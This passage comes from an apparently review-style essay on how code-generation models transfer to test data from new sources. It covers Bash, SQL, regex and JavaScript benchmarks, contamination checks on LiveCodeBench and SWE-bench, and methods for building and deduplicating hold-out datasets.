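Wrong labels complicate all these comparisons. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had experts check two popular test sets and found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow. Part of a measured drop between sources could therefore come from errors in one source's labels, as with the machine-written Bash descriptions.

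Training on better labels also seems to improve performance on data from other sources. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL* compared two copies of the same large model, one trained on BIRD's original training set and the other on a corrected version.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports that the copy of the model trained on corrected labels generalised more broadly, including to a SQL dialect absent from its training data. This makes it more plausible that the wrong descriptions in the generated Bash dataset also hurt transfer.

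It is less clear how much current models depend on familiar phrasing. *LLMSQL* (2025) fine-tuned models on a cleaned version of WikiSQL and attributes their gains to a better grasp of that dataset's structures and conventions, which might not help on another dataset. *BenchPress* (2025) lists as an open question whether models with high scores on Spider and BIRD have overfitted to the standard wording of those datasets' questions.

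### Regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches some strings of text and rejects others. For example, `[0-9]{4}` matches any four digits. Regexes can be graded more reliably than Bash commands. If two regexes use only the classical operators, a program can determine exactly whether they accept the same strings, so a model doesn't lose points for a correct answer that looks different from the reference.

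*Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of making training data. For the older dataset, NL-Turk, researchers sampled 10,000 random regexes from a simple grammar, described them in machine-written English and paid online workers to rephrase the descriptions. For their own dataset, StructuredRegex, Ye and colleagues designed a grammar around patterns from real questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They showed workers an abstract drawing of each regex and asked them to describe it in their own words, which produced 3,520 descriptions.

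The test on real data used 51 requests that people had posted on Stack Overflow. They averaged about 25 words, compared with 12 in NL-Turk and 33 in StructuredRegex. With constants and numbers masked, 84.3% of the Stack Overflow regexes had a match in StructuredRegex, but only 23.5% had one in NL-Turk.

A network trained on NL-Turk got 60.2% of its own test set right and none of the 51 real requests. Ye and colleagues raised the test-set score to 83.8% by discarding answers that conflicted with example strings, but this wouldn't have helped on the real requests, because the right regex was never among the network's candidates. NL-Turk covers about 12 of the 51 real regexes, and the network failed on those too, so missing structures can't be the whole explanation. The longer and less formulaic English probably contributed.

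The best system trained on StructuredRegex solved 7 of the 51 real requests (13.7%). It also used example strings to rule out partial regexes that could never match them. Because there were so few requests, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 7% to 26%. Still, the smaller dataset transferred better than the larger one, as the ChatGPT pairs did for Bash.

StructuredRegex also includes the closest thing to the test of phrasing that the Bash data lack. Ye and colleagues reserved some of the workers for a second test set, so none of the training descriptions came from them. The grammar, the drawings and the instructions stayed the same. Changing only the writers lowered the best system's accuracy from 48.2% on descriptions by the usual workers to 36.0% on those by the reserved ones. It did worse on all three main types of regex, so a different mix of types can't explain the 12-point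 drop.

Performance fell another 22 points when the test data moved from the reserved workers to Stack Overflow. The writers changed again, but so did the regexes and the reasons for writing. Ye and colleagues mention that some real requests contain many constants and that programmers use more formal language.

By 2024, research on this question had moved from these networks to large language models. In *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a regex benchmark for these models from real-world data because they found no existing benchmark with robust tests. The benchmark also checks whether a generated regex is so slow on certain inputs that an attacker could use it to disable a service.

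### Functions from unfamiliar projects

General-purpose code varies between companies and projects. In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this variation using JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from GitHub. They grouped the functions by organisation, project and folder, and kept the test groups out of the training data.

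They then adapted models with a few examples, taken either from the same group as the test functions or from random groups. Both conditions used the same test functions, so differences in test difficulty can't explain the gap.

Their smaller model, CodeT5, had a large gap when it summarised code in English. With 32 examples from the same project, it scored 16.8 on BLEU, the word-overlap measure. With 32 examples from elsewhere, it scored 5.8. When it wrote code from an English description, the gap was much smaller. The scores below are for CodeBLEU, which compares the wording and structure of the code with a reference:

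| Test group | 32 examples from the same group | 32 examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| Project | 18.6 | 14.7 |
| Organisation | 16.4 | 14.4 |

Arakelyan and colleagues call this difference "next to negligible". That is fair for folders, where eight examples from elsewhere even gave a slightly better score than eight from the same folder, but less fair for projects, where examples from the same project raised the score by more than a quarter.

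They attribute this to writing code being the harder task. If a model does it poorly everywhere, it can't do much worse on an unfamiliar project. As evidence, they cite Codex, a larger OpenAI model that wrote better code and had a wider gap. It scored 24.6 with eight examples from the same project and 17.5 with eight from elsewhere. But size wasn't the only difference, since Codex saw its examples in the prompt, while CodeT5's training adjusted its weights.

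Another of their results fits less well with the explanation that low scores hid the effect of unfamiliar projects. They trained CodeT5 on all of the CodeSearchNet training groups, and then on the training functions most similar to the test inputs. Its code now scored between about 27 and 29, high enough that a hidden effect should have become visible. Yet models trained this way could beat models that had learned from 32 examples of the test group itself. This isn't decisive either, because the models trained on similar functions had more examples, and the researchers had chosen those examples to suit the test.

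A third possibility is that summaries depend more on local habits than code does, since code depends more on what the function has to do. Developers on one project may describe every function in a short phrase, while those on another write full sentences and list the inputs. A model can learn such a habit from a few examples, and following it greatly raises a score based on word overlap.

All these groups came from one collection process, so moving between them is a milder change than moving from NL2Bash to the generated dataset. Arakelyan and colleagues also changed the source itself, taking test functions from The Vault, a separate dataset that also draws on GitHub. They processed it as much like CodeSearchNet as they could, but training on similar CodeSearchNet functions helped less on these functions. They suspect this was due to subtle differences in how the two datasets were collected.

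### The cases side by side

For SQL and regexes, the two scores in each row of the table come from different tests. For JavaScript, they come from the same test, and "same source" means that the model's examples came from the project in question.

| Task and measure | Training source | Test source | Same-source score | Cross-source score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, right result | Spider and WikiSQL | GeoQuery | 69.0% | 41.6% |
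| SQL, right result | Spider and WikiSQL | Scholar | 69.0% | 0.5% |
| SQL, right result | BIRD (Qwen3-4B) | Spider | 68.0% | 81.9% |
| Regex, equivalent pattern | NL-Turk | Stack Overflow | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| Regex, equivalent pattern | StructuredRegex | Stack Overflow | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| JavaScript, CodeBLEU | Other projects (CodeT5) | Unfamiliar project | 18.6 | 14.7 |
| JavaScript, CodeBLEU | Other projects (Codex) | Unfamiliar project | 24.6 | 17.5 |

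The near-total failures, at 0.5% and 0.0%, are as severe as those in the Bash transfer table. Both involve older networks trained on requests in a narrow style and tested on requests that assumed more knowledge or described more complicated outputs. Dataset size predicted transfer poorly for regexes, as it did for Bash.

Transfer worked best between similar datasets for a model with broad earlier training, as with Qwen3-4B on BIRD and Spider. CodeT5's small drop in scores is harder to interpret because its scores were low in both conditions.

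The tasks can't be ranked by the size of their drops, because they are scored differently. A SQL query counts as right if it returns the right result on one database, which can happen by luck, whereas a regex has to match exactly the same strings as the reference. CodeBLEU gives partial credit for code that may not run, and the competition score for Bash can fall below zero. Even within SQL, *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) warns that the main benchmarks are not interchangeable, since Spider mostly tests how well a model combines parts of a query, while BIRD tests how well it copes with realistic databases. A loss of 4 points of CodeBLEU between projects could make as many functions unusable as a loss of 27 points between Spider and GeoQuery does queries.

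## Do large language models still fail on tasks from a new source?

The models in the Bash transfer table learned to write commands from fewer than 70,000 pairs, while ChatGPT was trained on a large part of the public web. In 2023, Fu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the NL2Bash test requests zero-shot, meaning without fine-tuning or example pairs. It scored 80.6%, while the best model trained for the task had scored about 53%.

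If this is a competition score, like the paper's other results, it narrows the possible share of successes more than a score of −13% does. A request can score at most 1, and a request with no usable command scores 0 or less, so an average of 0.806 means that at least 80.6% of the requests received a command with a positive score.

ChatGPT's training data may have included NL2Bash, which could contaminate the result. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but trust the result because ChatGPT scored 80% or more on each of the training, development and test parts of the corpus.

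That comparison would be informative for a model trained only on the training part, because memorised pairs would raise its score only there. But all three parts of NL2Bash were equally public, and a web crawler that collected one had probably collected the others. ChatGPT would score high on every part whether it had memorised the whole corpus or had never seen it but knew Bash well. Equal scores are therefore evidence only against a leak confined to the training part.

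The score is high enough to be a little suspicious. The competition score penalises a correct command that uses a different utility from the reference, so a model that worked only from the request should often lose points. It would lose fewer if it had seen the references, or if it had learned which commands people usually post on forums for such tasks. Knowledge of the usual commands would be useful to anyone at a terminal, but the score can't distinguish it from memorisation of the references.

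Fu and colleagues generated 71,705 new pairs, which ChatGPT was much less likely to have been trained on, but they don't report its score on them. A high score would have been good evidence of generalisation, though a low one would have been hard to interpret because many of the English descriptions may be wrong.

### What is a new source for a model trained on the web?

If a model was trained only on NL2Bash, anyone can check whether a test pair, utility or flag occurs in its training data. This is rarely possible for large language models, because their developers rarely publish the training data. Even when researchers choose the training data themselves, it can contain material they meant to leave out.

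Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, trained some models only on Python, some only on Java and some only on JavaScript. They selected files by extension and dropped any that a parser for the language couldn't read. They built the tests by using fixed rules to convert the statements and test cases of basic Python problems into more than ten other languages.

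The models could write working code in languages outside their intended training data. Models trained on Python did well on JavaScript and Java problems, but models trained on Java or JavaScript solved almost no Python problems. A general ability to program should have helped in both directions.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues suggest "data spillover" as the explanation. Python web projects often contain JavaScript stored as text, which filtering by file extension does not remove. Java files seldom contain Python. Models trained on all three languages did no better on Python than the Python-only models, but clearly better on JavaScript than the JavaScript-only models, as one would expect if the data for the other languages contained plenty of JavaScript but little Python.

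Spillover is only a partial explanation. A model trained only on Java solved 20% of problems unaided and 36% when the prompt included a Python solution, so it could make some use of a language it had hardly seen.

The experiment produced another case in which choosing a model by a same-source test would have led to the wrong choice. The multilingual models made worse predictions than the single-language ones on withheld code in each training language, but the larger multilingual models solved more of the test problems in every language.

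Bash is especially likely to appear elsewhere in a model's training data. If a developer removed every NL2Bash pair, the data would still include the forum threads from which the freelancers copied their commands, along with installation instructions, build scripts and Python programs that call the shell. The test set would no longer be contaminated in the narrow sense, but it would hardly come from a new source.

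A source can be partly new to a large model, and people outside the developer usually cannot measure how new it is. Researchers have instead tested models on tasks newer than their training data, on reworded versions of tasks they may have seen, or on newly collected tasks of a similar kind.

### Tasks newer than the model

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three programming-contest websites and records the date of each contest. The paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. The score is the share of generated programs that pass every test. Evaluators can use the contest dates to avoid contamination by scoring a model only on problems published after its cutoff, the date its training data end.

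Several models did much worse on later LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, released around September 2023, solved about 60% of the problems from May and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after its stated cutoff in the autumn of 2023. Mistral's code model, Codestral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

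The most likely explanation for the drop is that DeepSeek's and OpenAI's training data included old LeetCode problems. Two comparisons by Jain and colleagues count against the possibility that harder problems caused it. Other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, showed no similar drop on the same LeetCode problems, and all the models' scores stayed fairly stable on AtCoder problems.

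LeetCode's September problems, however, came from the same website as its May problems, and presumably from the same sort of author. Testing on them is therefore a same-source test, in the terms used for Bash, but without leaked answers. It can show that a model has memorised particular problems, but a model that has learned only how to solve LeetCode problems will still pass.

Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with their scores on HumanEval+, which adds more thorough tests to HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems. Most base models and commercial models scored about as well on both. Many openly available fine-tuned models did well only on HumanEval+. The smallest fine-tuned DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Two others beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but scored more than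 20 points below it on LiveCodeBench.

A difference in difficulty can't explain this split, because it should affect both groups. Jain and colleagues suspect overfitting to HumanEval and think the open models' fine-tuning data were too uniform. If so, a model can still overfit during fine-tuning, even after broad pre-training. The base models ranked similarly on both tests, and the gap appeared after fine-tuning.

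### Separating contamination from the passage of time

Scores can also fall after the cutoff without contamination. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions about future events. They used only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better, relative to human forecasters, on the earlier questions than on the later ones. A model's knowledge goes out of date, and this looks like leakage under the usual check. They also prove that scores and dates alone cannot separate the two effects, however many questions are added.

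Contest problems depend less on current events, but their difficulty and style can still drift. Zhang and Stadie therefore compared each model with others that had later cutoffs. Take the problems from just before and just after some date. Let a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> be the tested model's scores on the earlier and later problems, and b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> the comparison models' scores. The jump is

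J = (a<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>1</sub>) − (a<sub>2</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>)

If later problems are harder and lower both scores equally, the effect cancels. The comparison models had cutoffs in 2025, later than every date tested, so contamination in those models should affect scores before and after each date about equally. A contaminated model should have a positive jump only at its own cutoff.

They applied this to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using windows of 160 days on either side of each date. The jumps, in percentage points, were:

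| Date tried | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+9.0** | +1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **+9.5** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically distinguishable from zero. The +12.8 is larger, but its window runs past the end of the dataset, so it has a very wide margin of error.

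This is better evidence of contamination than a simple drop. But subtracting nine points would not necessarily correct either model's score, because the method measures the jump near the cutoff. Extending the result to older problems requires an assumption that the code data did not support, as Zhang and Stadie found. The jump may also understate contamination, since people keep posting solutions for months after a contest and a problem from just before the cutoff has had little time to spread.

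The effect of contamination depends heavily on how many copies of a test problem are in the training data. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed Hubble, a set of language models that other researchers had trained in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on certain benchmark documents, each repeated a known number of times, and its twin was trained without them. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, sixteen by about 21, and 256 by about 40. These were question-answering tests, so the figures for code may differ, but they suggest that contamination is a matter of degree.

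Testing only on newer problems also has drawbacks. *CurveShift* (2026) filters LiveCodeBench results, keeping one only if the problem came out after the model. This leaves about 15% of the results and a different mix of problems for each model. A difference between two models' filtered scores may therefore partly reflect which months their problems came from.

### Rewritten tasks

Another way to counter memorisation is to reword the task. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but this drop was no longer clear on the rewritten versions.

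Zhang and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop does not show that the rewritten test is free of contamination. They looked at this more directly with OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They chose 40 scientific papers from those data and tested the model on two kinds of question about each, fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstract and questions composed by a language model. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper came first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones, although the model had trained on every paper.

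Rewording can hide the link to a training document without making the material new. A reworded contest problem has the same solution, so a model that learned the solution from the original may still be able to use it. Rewording can also change the difficulty, so if a model does worse on the new version, it may have lost a memorised cue, or the new version may just be less clear.

These results make a flat curve hard to interpret in newer tests too. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems in which some information is hidden at the start, reports no sharp drop by release year for six model configurations, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each year, it averages the scores on all problems from that year onwards, which can make a sudden fall look gradual. Suppose there are 100 problems from each year from 2021 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those up to 2023 and 40%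 of the later ones. The averages would be 52%, 50%, 47%, 40% and 40%, so the 20-point fall would appear as several smaller ones. The gradual curves make an extreme effect less likely but are compatible with a moderate one.

### Harder tasks and flawed tests

The SWE-bench benchmarks are closer to ordinary software work than contest problems, which are short and self-contained. A model receives an existing project's code and a description of a change, and must edit the code so that new tests pass and existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks, became a standard measure of progress after OpenAI published it in August 2024.

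OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI found three leading models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had memorised some of the original fixes. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in the change, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, though GPT-5.2 is OpenAI's own model.

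OpenAI also audited 138 of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Researchers who looked only at the scores would have counted these failures as limits of the models.

Contamination raises the score and flawed tests lower it, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because flawed tests also favour models that remember the original fix. If a test requires a particular function name that the task description never mentions, a capable programmer working from the description will probably fail, while a model that remembers the fix will pass. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%, and much of any further gain could come from knowing or guessing details that the description leaves out. The competition score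 for Bash has a similar bias.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes SWE-bench Pro as more difficult than its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript rather than Python alone. A model could score lower on Pro because of less contamination, unfamiliar languages, longer tasks or different tests, so the gap can't be read as the effect of a new source.

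The source is also only partly new. In the post about its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI explains that both benchmarks get their tasks the same way, by automatically extracting past changes from the histories of software projects. The main difference in sourcing is that Pro uses private projects as well as public ones.

Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The tasks and tests didn't change, so the models must have become more capable, learned something specific to these tasks, or worked with better supporting software. Impossible tests can't have been the main reason for the initial 23.3%, because a later model could pass the tests for a large majority of the tasks failed at first. But the rise doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to tasks gathered in another way. Eight months is long enough for discussion of a public benchmark, and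 perhaps its solutions, to enter the training data of new models.

### Bash in 2026

In *BashCoder-R1*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest recent figures for Bash. Their system produced fully acceptable code for 90.04% of single-line tasks and 73.18% of multi-line tasks. At face value, these results are far better than the negative scores of 2023.

Yu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in three stages. They first continued its pre-training on 676,524 Bash scripts and 300,000 samples of more general text. They then fine-tuned it on 12,334 examples, each with a request, written reasoning and code. DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger general-purpose model, drafted the reasoning, and six experienced administrators reviewed and corrected it.

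The last stage used reinforcement learning on 1,824 of the harder examples. The model wrote several answers to each request, and a program calculated a reward for each one:

R = 0.3 × syntax + 0.5 × robustness + 0.2 × format

Each term in the reward is 0 or 1, and none depends on whether the code does what the user asked. The syntax term is 1 if Bash can parse the code. The robustness term is 1 if shellcheck, which checks shell scripts for risky code without running them, reports no issues. The format term is 1 if the answer contains at least three steps of reasoning before the code.

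For evaluation, Yu and colleagues built BashBench, which has 773 single-line and 179 multi-line tasks. They describe the tasks as completely isolated from the training data, but they don't describe a check for near-duplicates between the two or explain how the tasks' origin differs from that of the training examples. Each task comes with a test that runs the code in a temporary folder. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote these tests, and people reviewed all of them. The headline figure, called the full rate, is the share of answers that parse, satisfy shellcheck and pass the test. The functional rate requires only the last of these:

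| Model | Functional rate, single-line | Functional rate, multi-line | Full rate, single-line | Full rate, multi-line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashCoder-R1 | 93.01% | 93.85% | 90.04% | 73.18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 93.01% | 89.39% | 65.33% | 60.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 93.01% | 93.30% | 43.86% | 30.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 92.88% | 91.06% | 42.95% | 11.17% |

The last row is a model of the same family and size as BashCoder-R1, with no further training. On the functional rate, BashCoder-R1 beats it by only one task out of 773 on single-line commands and five out of 179 on scripts. Almost all of the improvement in the full rate comes from satisfying shellcheck, which was also the largest part of the training reward.

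That improvement may still be useful. Shellcheck catches real hazards, such as a script that mishandles file names with spaces, and the model learned to avoid them on tasks outside its training set. But shellcheck also flags minor style problems, and a single warning fails an answer. The full rate mostly measures how well the model learned the rules it was rewarded for following, so it is poor evidence of how well the model handles requests from a new source.

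The functional rate also has problems. Six other models have the same score as BashCoder-R1 on single-line tasks, 93.01%. Yu and colleagues explain that the same 54 tasks fail for every model, because their tests require formats or timing that no model gets right. Other tests seem too lenient. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, has a functional rate of 89.91%, although only 84.22% of its commands can be parsed, so at least 44 commands passed their tests despite failing the syntax check. Some tests may pass whatever the command does, or the two checks may have received different versions of the answer. Bash can also run the first lines of a long script before it reaches an error, but that explanation is less convincing for single-line commands.

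Another concern is that the tests may favour a model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, because DeepSeek also wrote the tests. If DeepSeek tends to assume a particular output format, its tests may require that format, and the trained model may have learned to produce it. The results don't suggest a large effect, since DeepSeek itself only ties with other models on single-line tasks and trails several of them on multi-line ones.

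In their section on threats to validity, Yu and colleagues note that shellcheck can't detect errors that appear only when a script runs. They also warn that the results may not hold for other operating systems or an organisation's own scripting conventions. They don't discuss the use of DeepSeek for both the training data and the tests, or the use of shellcheck for both the reward and the score.

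The general-purpose models in the comparison are more informative about transfer than BashCoder-R1, because none of them had received Yu and colleagues' training. Many still passed about nine in ten functional tests. This would be strong evidence that pre-trained models can handle Bash requests from a source they weren't prepared for, if the tests were more dependable. Westenfelder and colleagues' hand-verified test set is a sounder basis for that claim.

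### Has broad pre-training solved the problem or hidden it?

Some of the old failures have almost certainly gone. Training data from the web covers far more utilities, and far more ways of asking for the same thing, than the generated pairs used to train the network. Spillover is part of the reason, and it benefits users. It doesn't matter to someone who needs a JavaScript function that the model learned JavaScript from Python files.

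On this view, the distinction between sources matters less because most requests now resemble something in the training data. The contamination measured so far in code is also small compared with the failures in the transfer table. Zhang and Stadie's jumps of about nine points are well below the gaps of 38 and 65 points between the Bash models, even allowing for the different scores.

The opposite view is that the tests have become worse at detecting the failure. Researchers testing the Bash models could choose a dataset that the model had certainly not seen. Any dataset that has been public for a while may now be in a model's training data, so a good score on it could reflect either generalisation or memorisation. The fine-tuned open models that did well on HumanEval+ but badly on LiveCodeBench still failed on tasks from a new source despite their pre-training, and a test on HumanEval+ alone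 would have missed this.

Public text also doesn't cover some differences between sources. A company may have its own command-line tools, or expect every script to write its results to a certain folder. A model has no way to learn this unless someone provides the information, just as no text-to-SQL model could determine whether a dataset's annotators wanted the titles of papers or their identification numbers. Including the documentation or a few examples in the prompt may be enough, but the system is then relying on the prompt for this information rather than on its training.

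The first view has the better evidence for ordinary requests about well-known tools, where it would be very surprising if models again scored no better than a program that always answers `find`. There is much less evidence for private tools and local conventions, because the benchmarks with published results consist mostly of public material. SWE-bench Pro's private projects could supply some. The rise to 80.3% was on the public tasks, and comparing it with results on the private ones would be useful if someone first established that the two sets are equally difficult and have equally sound tests.

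## How should a hold-out dataset be built and its results reported?

Testing a model on private tools or local conventions takes newly collected data. Whoever collects the data first has to decide how it should differ from the training data, because a test can reveal the effect only of differences it contains. The main options are:

| Difference | How to make the test | What usually stays the same |
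|---|---|---|
| New requesters | Reserve everything written by some of the writers | The kinds of task and the instructions |
| New utilities | Remove every training pair that uses them | The writers and their style |
| New projects | Reserve whole projects or companies | The website and the filters |
| Later date | Train on older examples and test on newer ones | The website and its community |
| New program structure | Reserve certain templates, lengths or pieces of syntax | The writers and their conventions |
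| Different source | Collect the test data separately | Nothing by design |

A separately collected test set best shows how a model will do on data from elsewhere, but a drop in performance on it can have many causes. Other ways of building a hold-out set narrow down the cause but leave most other differences in the data untested.

### Splitting one collection in different ways

In *CodeS*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tried several ways of splitting the same collections of programs. Their models were trained to identify which task a programming-contest submission solved, not to write code. For each task, the researchers reserved some submissions as a shifted test set and divided the rest at random into a training set and a same-source test set.

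They chose the shifted submissions by programmer, by date, by their tokens (names, operators and punctuation), or by how much their syntax trees differed from the others. The table gives accuracy for 75 Python tasks, first on the same-source test and then on the shifted one:

| Shifted test set | Small network trained from scratch | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random submissions | 96.9% → 97.0% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
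| Other programmers | 96.5% → 96.5% | 98.3% → 98.5% |
| Latest submissions | 97.5% → 92.6% | 98.1% → 99.4% |
| Unusual tokens | 97.5% → 61.0% | 98.5% → 96.9% |
| Unusual syntax trees | 97.0% → 71.2% | 99.5% → 87.0% |

CodeBERT, which was pretrained on code in six programming languages, lost far less on unusual tokens than the small network. Testing on code from programmers not seen in training made no difference to either model. But on another collection, with 800 Python tasks, the small network lost 10 points on new programmers and only 0.1 points on unusual syntax trees. The name of a split therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model will lose on it.

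These splits also test less than their names suggest, because the "other programmers" were solving the same contest tasks as the programmers in the training set, and the latest submissions were new answers to old tasks. A model in use would also receive new tasks. Hu and colleagues reserved whole tasks in one split, but the small network scored 0% there only because a classifier can't output a task that is missing from its list. A Bash model that takes its output vocabulary from the training commands would fail in the same way on reserved utilities.

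*CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds splits based on complexity measures such as the number of nodes in a program's control-flow graph (a map of the orders in which its steps can run).

A date split can also be useful within one project. *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* points out that a company fine-tunes a model on its existing code and then uses it on code written later, so the test code should be newer than the training code. This is difficult with most datasets because they contain only a snapshot of each project. Reserving whole projects for testing has a different weakness, because researchers can keep those projects out of only the training data they control. Arakelyan and colleagues, who took their test projects from the CodeSearchNet collection, could not be sure that OpenAI's Codex had never trained on it.

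In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied splits by structure to code generation. They fine-tuned pre-trained models to write functions from English descriptions. For each split, they removed about 3% of the training examples, all of which shared a property, and tested the model on examples with that property. The property was a range of lengths, a language element such as `else`, or a kind of function. To find kinds of function, they used a code model to turn each program into a list of numbers and grouped the lists into 35 clusters.

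They then repeated the experiments with only half of those examples removed. The figures are exact matches, as a percentage of what the same model achieved when it trained on everything:

| Removed examples | CodeT5, all removed | CodeT5, half removed | CodeT5+, all removed | CodeT5+, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A band of middling lengths | 53.9 | 86.6 | 49.7 | 76.4 |
| The shortest or longest programs | 0.0 | 28.6 | 5.0 | 77.4 |
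| One language element | 16.5 | 93.9 | 48.0 | 67.2 |
| One kind of function | 31.9 | 37.6 | 39.7 | 66.0 |

Both models in each comparison are tested on the same examples, so the test's difficulty can't explain the losses. The pre-training data also included elements such as `else`, so exposure before fine-tuning didn't prevent the losses. The exact percentages are less certain. Even with all the training data, CodeT5 exactly matched only 22% of the full test set, so a score on a small part of it is probably based on few exact matches.

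A few examples overlooked in the training data can hide the weakness that a split is supposed to reveal. When half of the examples were removed, the remaining half made up only about 1.5% of the training data, but in four of the eight cases it restored more than half of the lost score.

Hajipour and colleagues removed examples rather than collecting another dataset because it is cheaper, gives more control, and avoids having to establish that two raw datasets really differ. Those are good reasons if the aim is to find which gaps in the training data hurt a model. But the removed and remaining requests come from the same writers, who follow the same conventions. Søgaard and colleagues also found that splits designed to be difficult overestimated performance on newly collected text in most of their language tasks. A good estimate of performance on another source therefore requires some data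 from that source.

### Collecting tasks and checking the answers

The best way to build a hold-out dataset is to start with real requests and then write the commands, the opposite of how the NL2Bash freelancers worked. Two people could each write a command for every request without seeing the other's answer. If their commands do different things, the request is probably ambiguous or one of the commands is wrong.

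The test set by Westenfelder and colleagues took over 100 hours to build and check. They first rejected 113 of the 224 Bash tasks in InterCode, then repaired 82 of the rejected tasks and discarded the other 31, which left 193 verified tasks. They wrote 117 more using tutorials and two books on the Linux command line. This makes 310 tasks, but the finished set has 300, and they don't explain the difference.

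They also wrote a second reference command for each task, and they describe the result as 600 pairs, 441% more than the 111 valid ones in InterCode. But the margin of error depends on the number of distinct tasks, which increased by 170%, from 111 to 300.

The second commands vary in quality. In the first 100 entries of *NL2SH ALFA*, the published dataset, 21 of them are identical to the first command. Others do something different. For "print running processes", the two references are `ps`, which by default lists the user's processes in the current terminal, and `ps -e`, which lists every process on the system. Either could be right, since the request is vague.

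An independent audit found further problems. Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens (2026), in *Local LLMs for NL2Bash*, reused the 300 tasks but excluded twelve because their scorer couldn't verify the answers. In each of the twelve, the two references either had no detectable effect or conflicted with each other. One excluded task was to announce system maintenance to all users with `wall`. For another 18 tasks, the original scoring was invalid because it missed some changes to the file system. Even after 100 hours of manual work, up to a tenth of the tasks had a problem. Asking a second team to run every reference before publication would probably have caught many of these problems.

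### Removing overlap with the training data

Westenfelder and colleagues built their training set from NL2Bash, three other public datasets and the tldr pages, a collection of short command examples. They removed every training row whose request or command exactly matched one in the test set. To catch reworded requests, they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They removed rows whose requests had a similarity above 0.9 to a test request, out of a maximum of 1. Together, the two steps removed 917 rows, about 2% of the total, and left 40,939.

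The removal seems to have been incomplete. The paper prints the example pairs from some models' prompts, which the researchers chose from the training set. Three of the commands in these pairs, `openssl version`, `uptime` and `getconf -a`, are also reference commands in the test set. Three tasks out of 300 can change a score by at most one percentage point, but the rest of the training set may contain other matches.

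Similarity has no natural cut-off. Jacobs and colleagues used a different embedding model and a threshold of 0.85 to remove test tasks from their own examples. Both methods would miss two request-command pairs if the requests were worded differently and the commands differed only in a file name. Comparing command templates as well, as the query split does for SQL, would catch them. Publishing scores at several thresholds would show whether the result depends on the threshold.

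Even perfect removal of near-duplicates from the training data would not turn a same-source test into a hold-out dataset. InterCode took its tasks from NL2Bash, so about 62% of the verified tasks (193 of 310) descend from a corpus that is also in the training set. Removal prevents a model from repeating known answers to these tasks, but it doesn't change who wrote the commands, which utilities they preferred, or how they described them.

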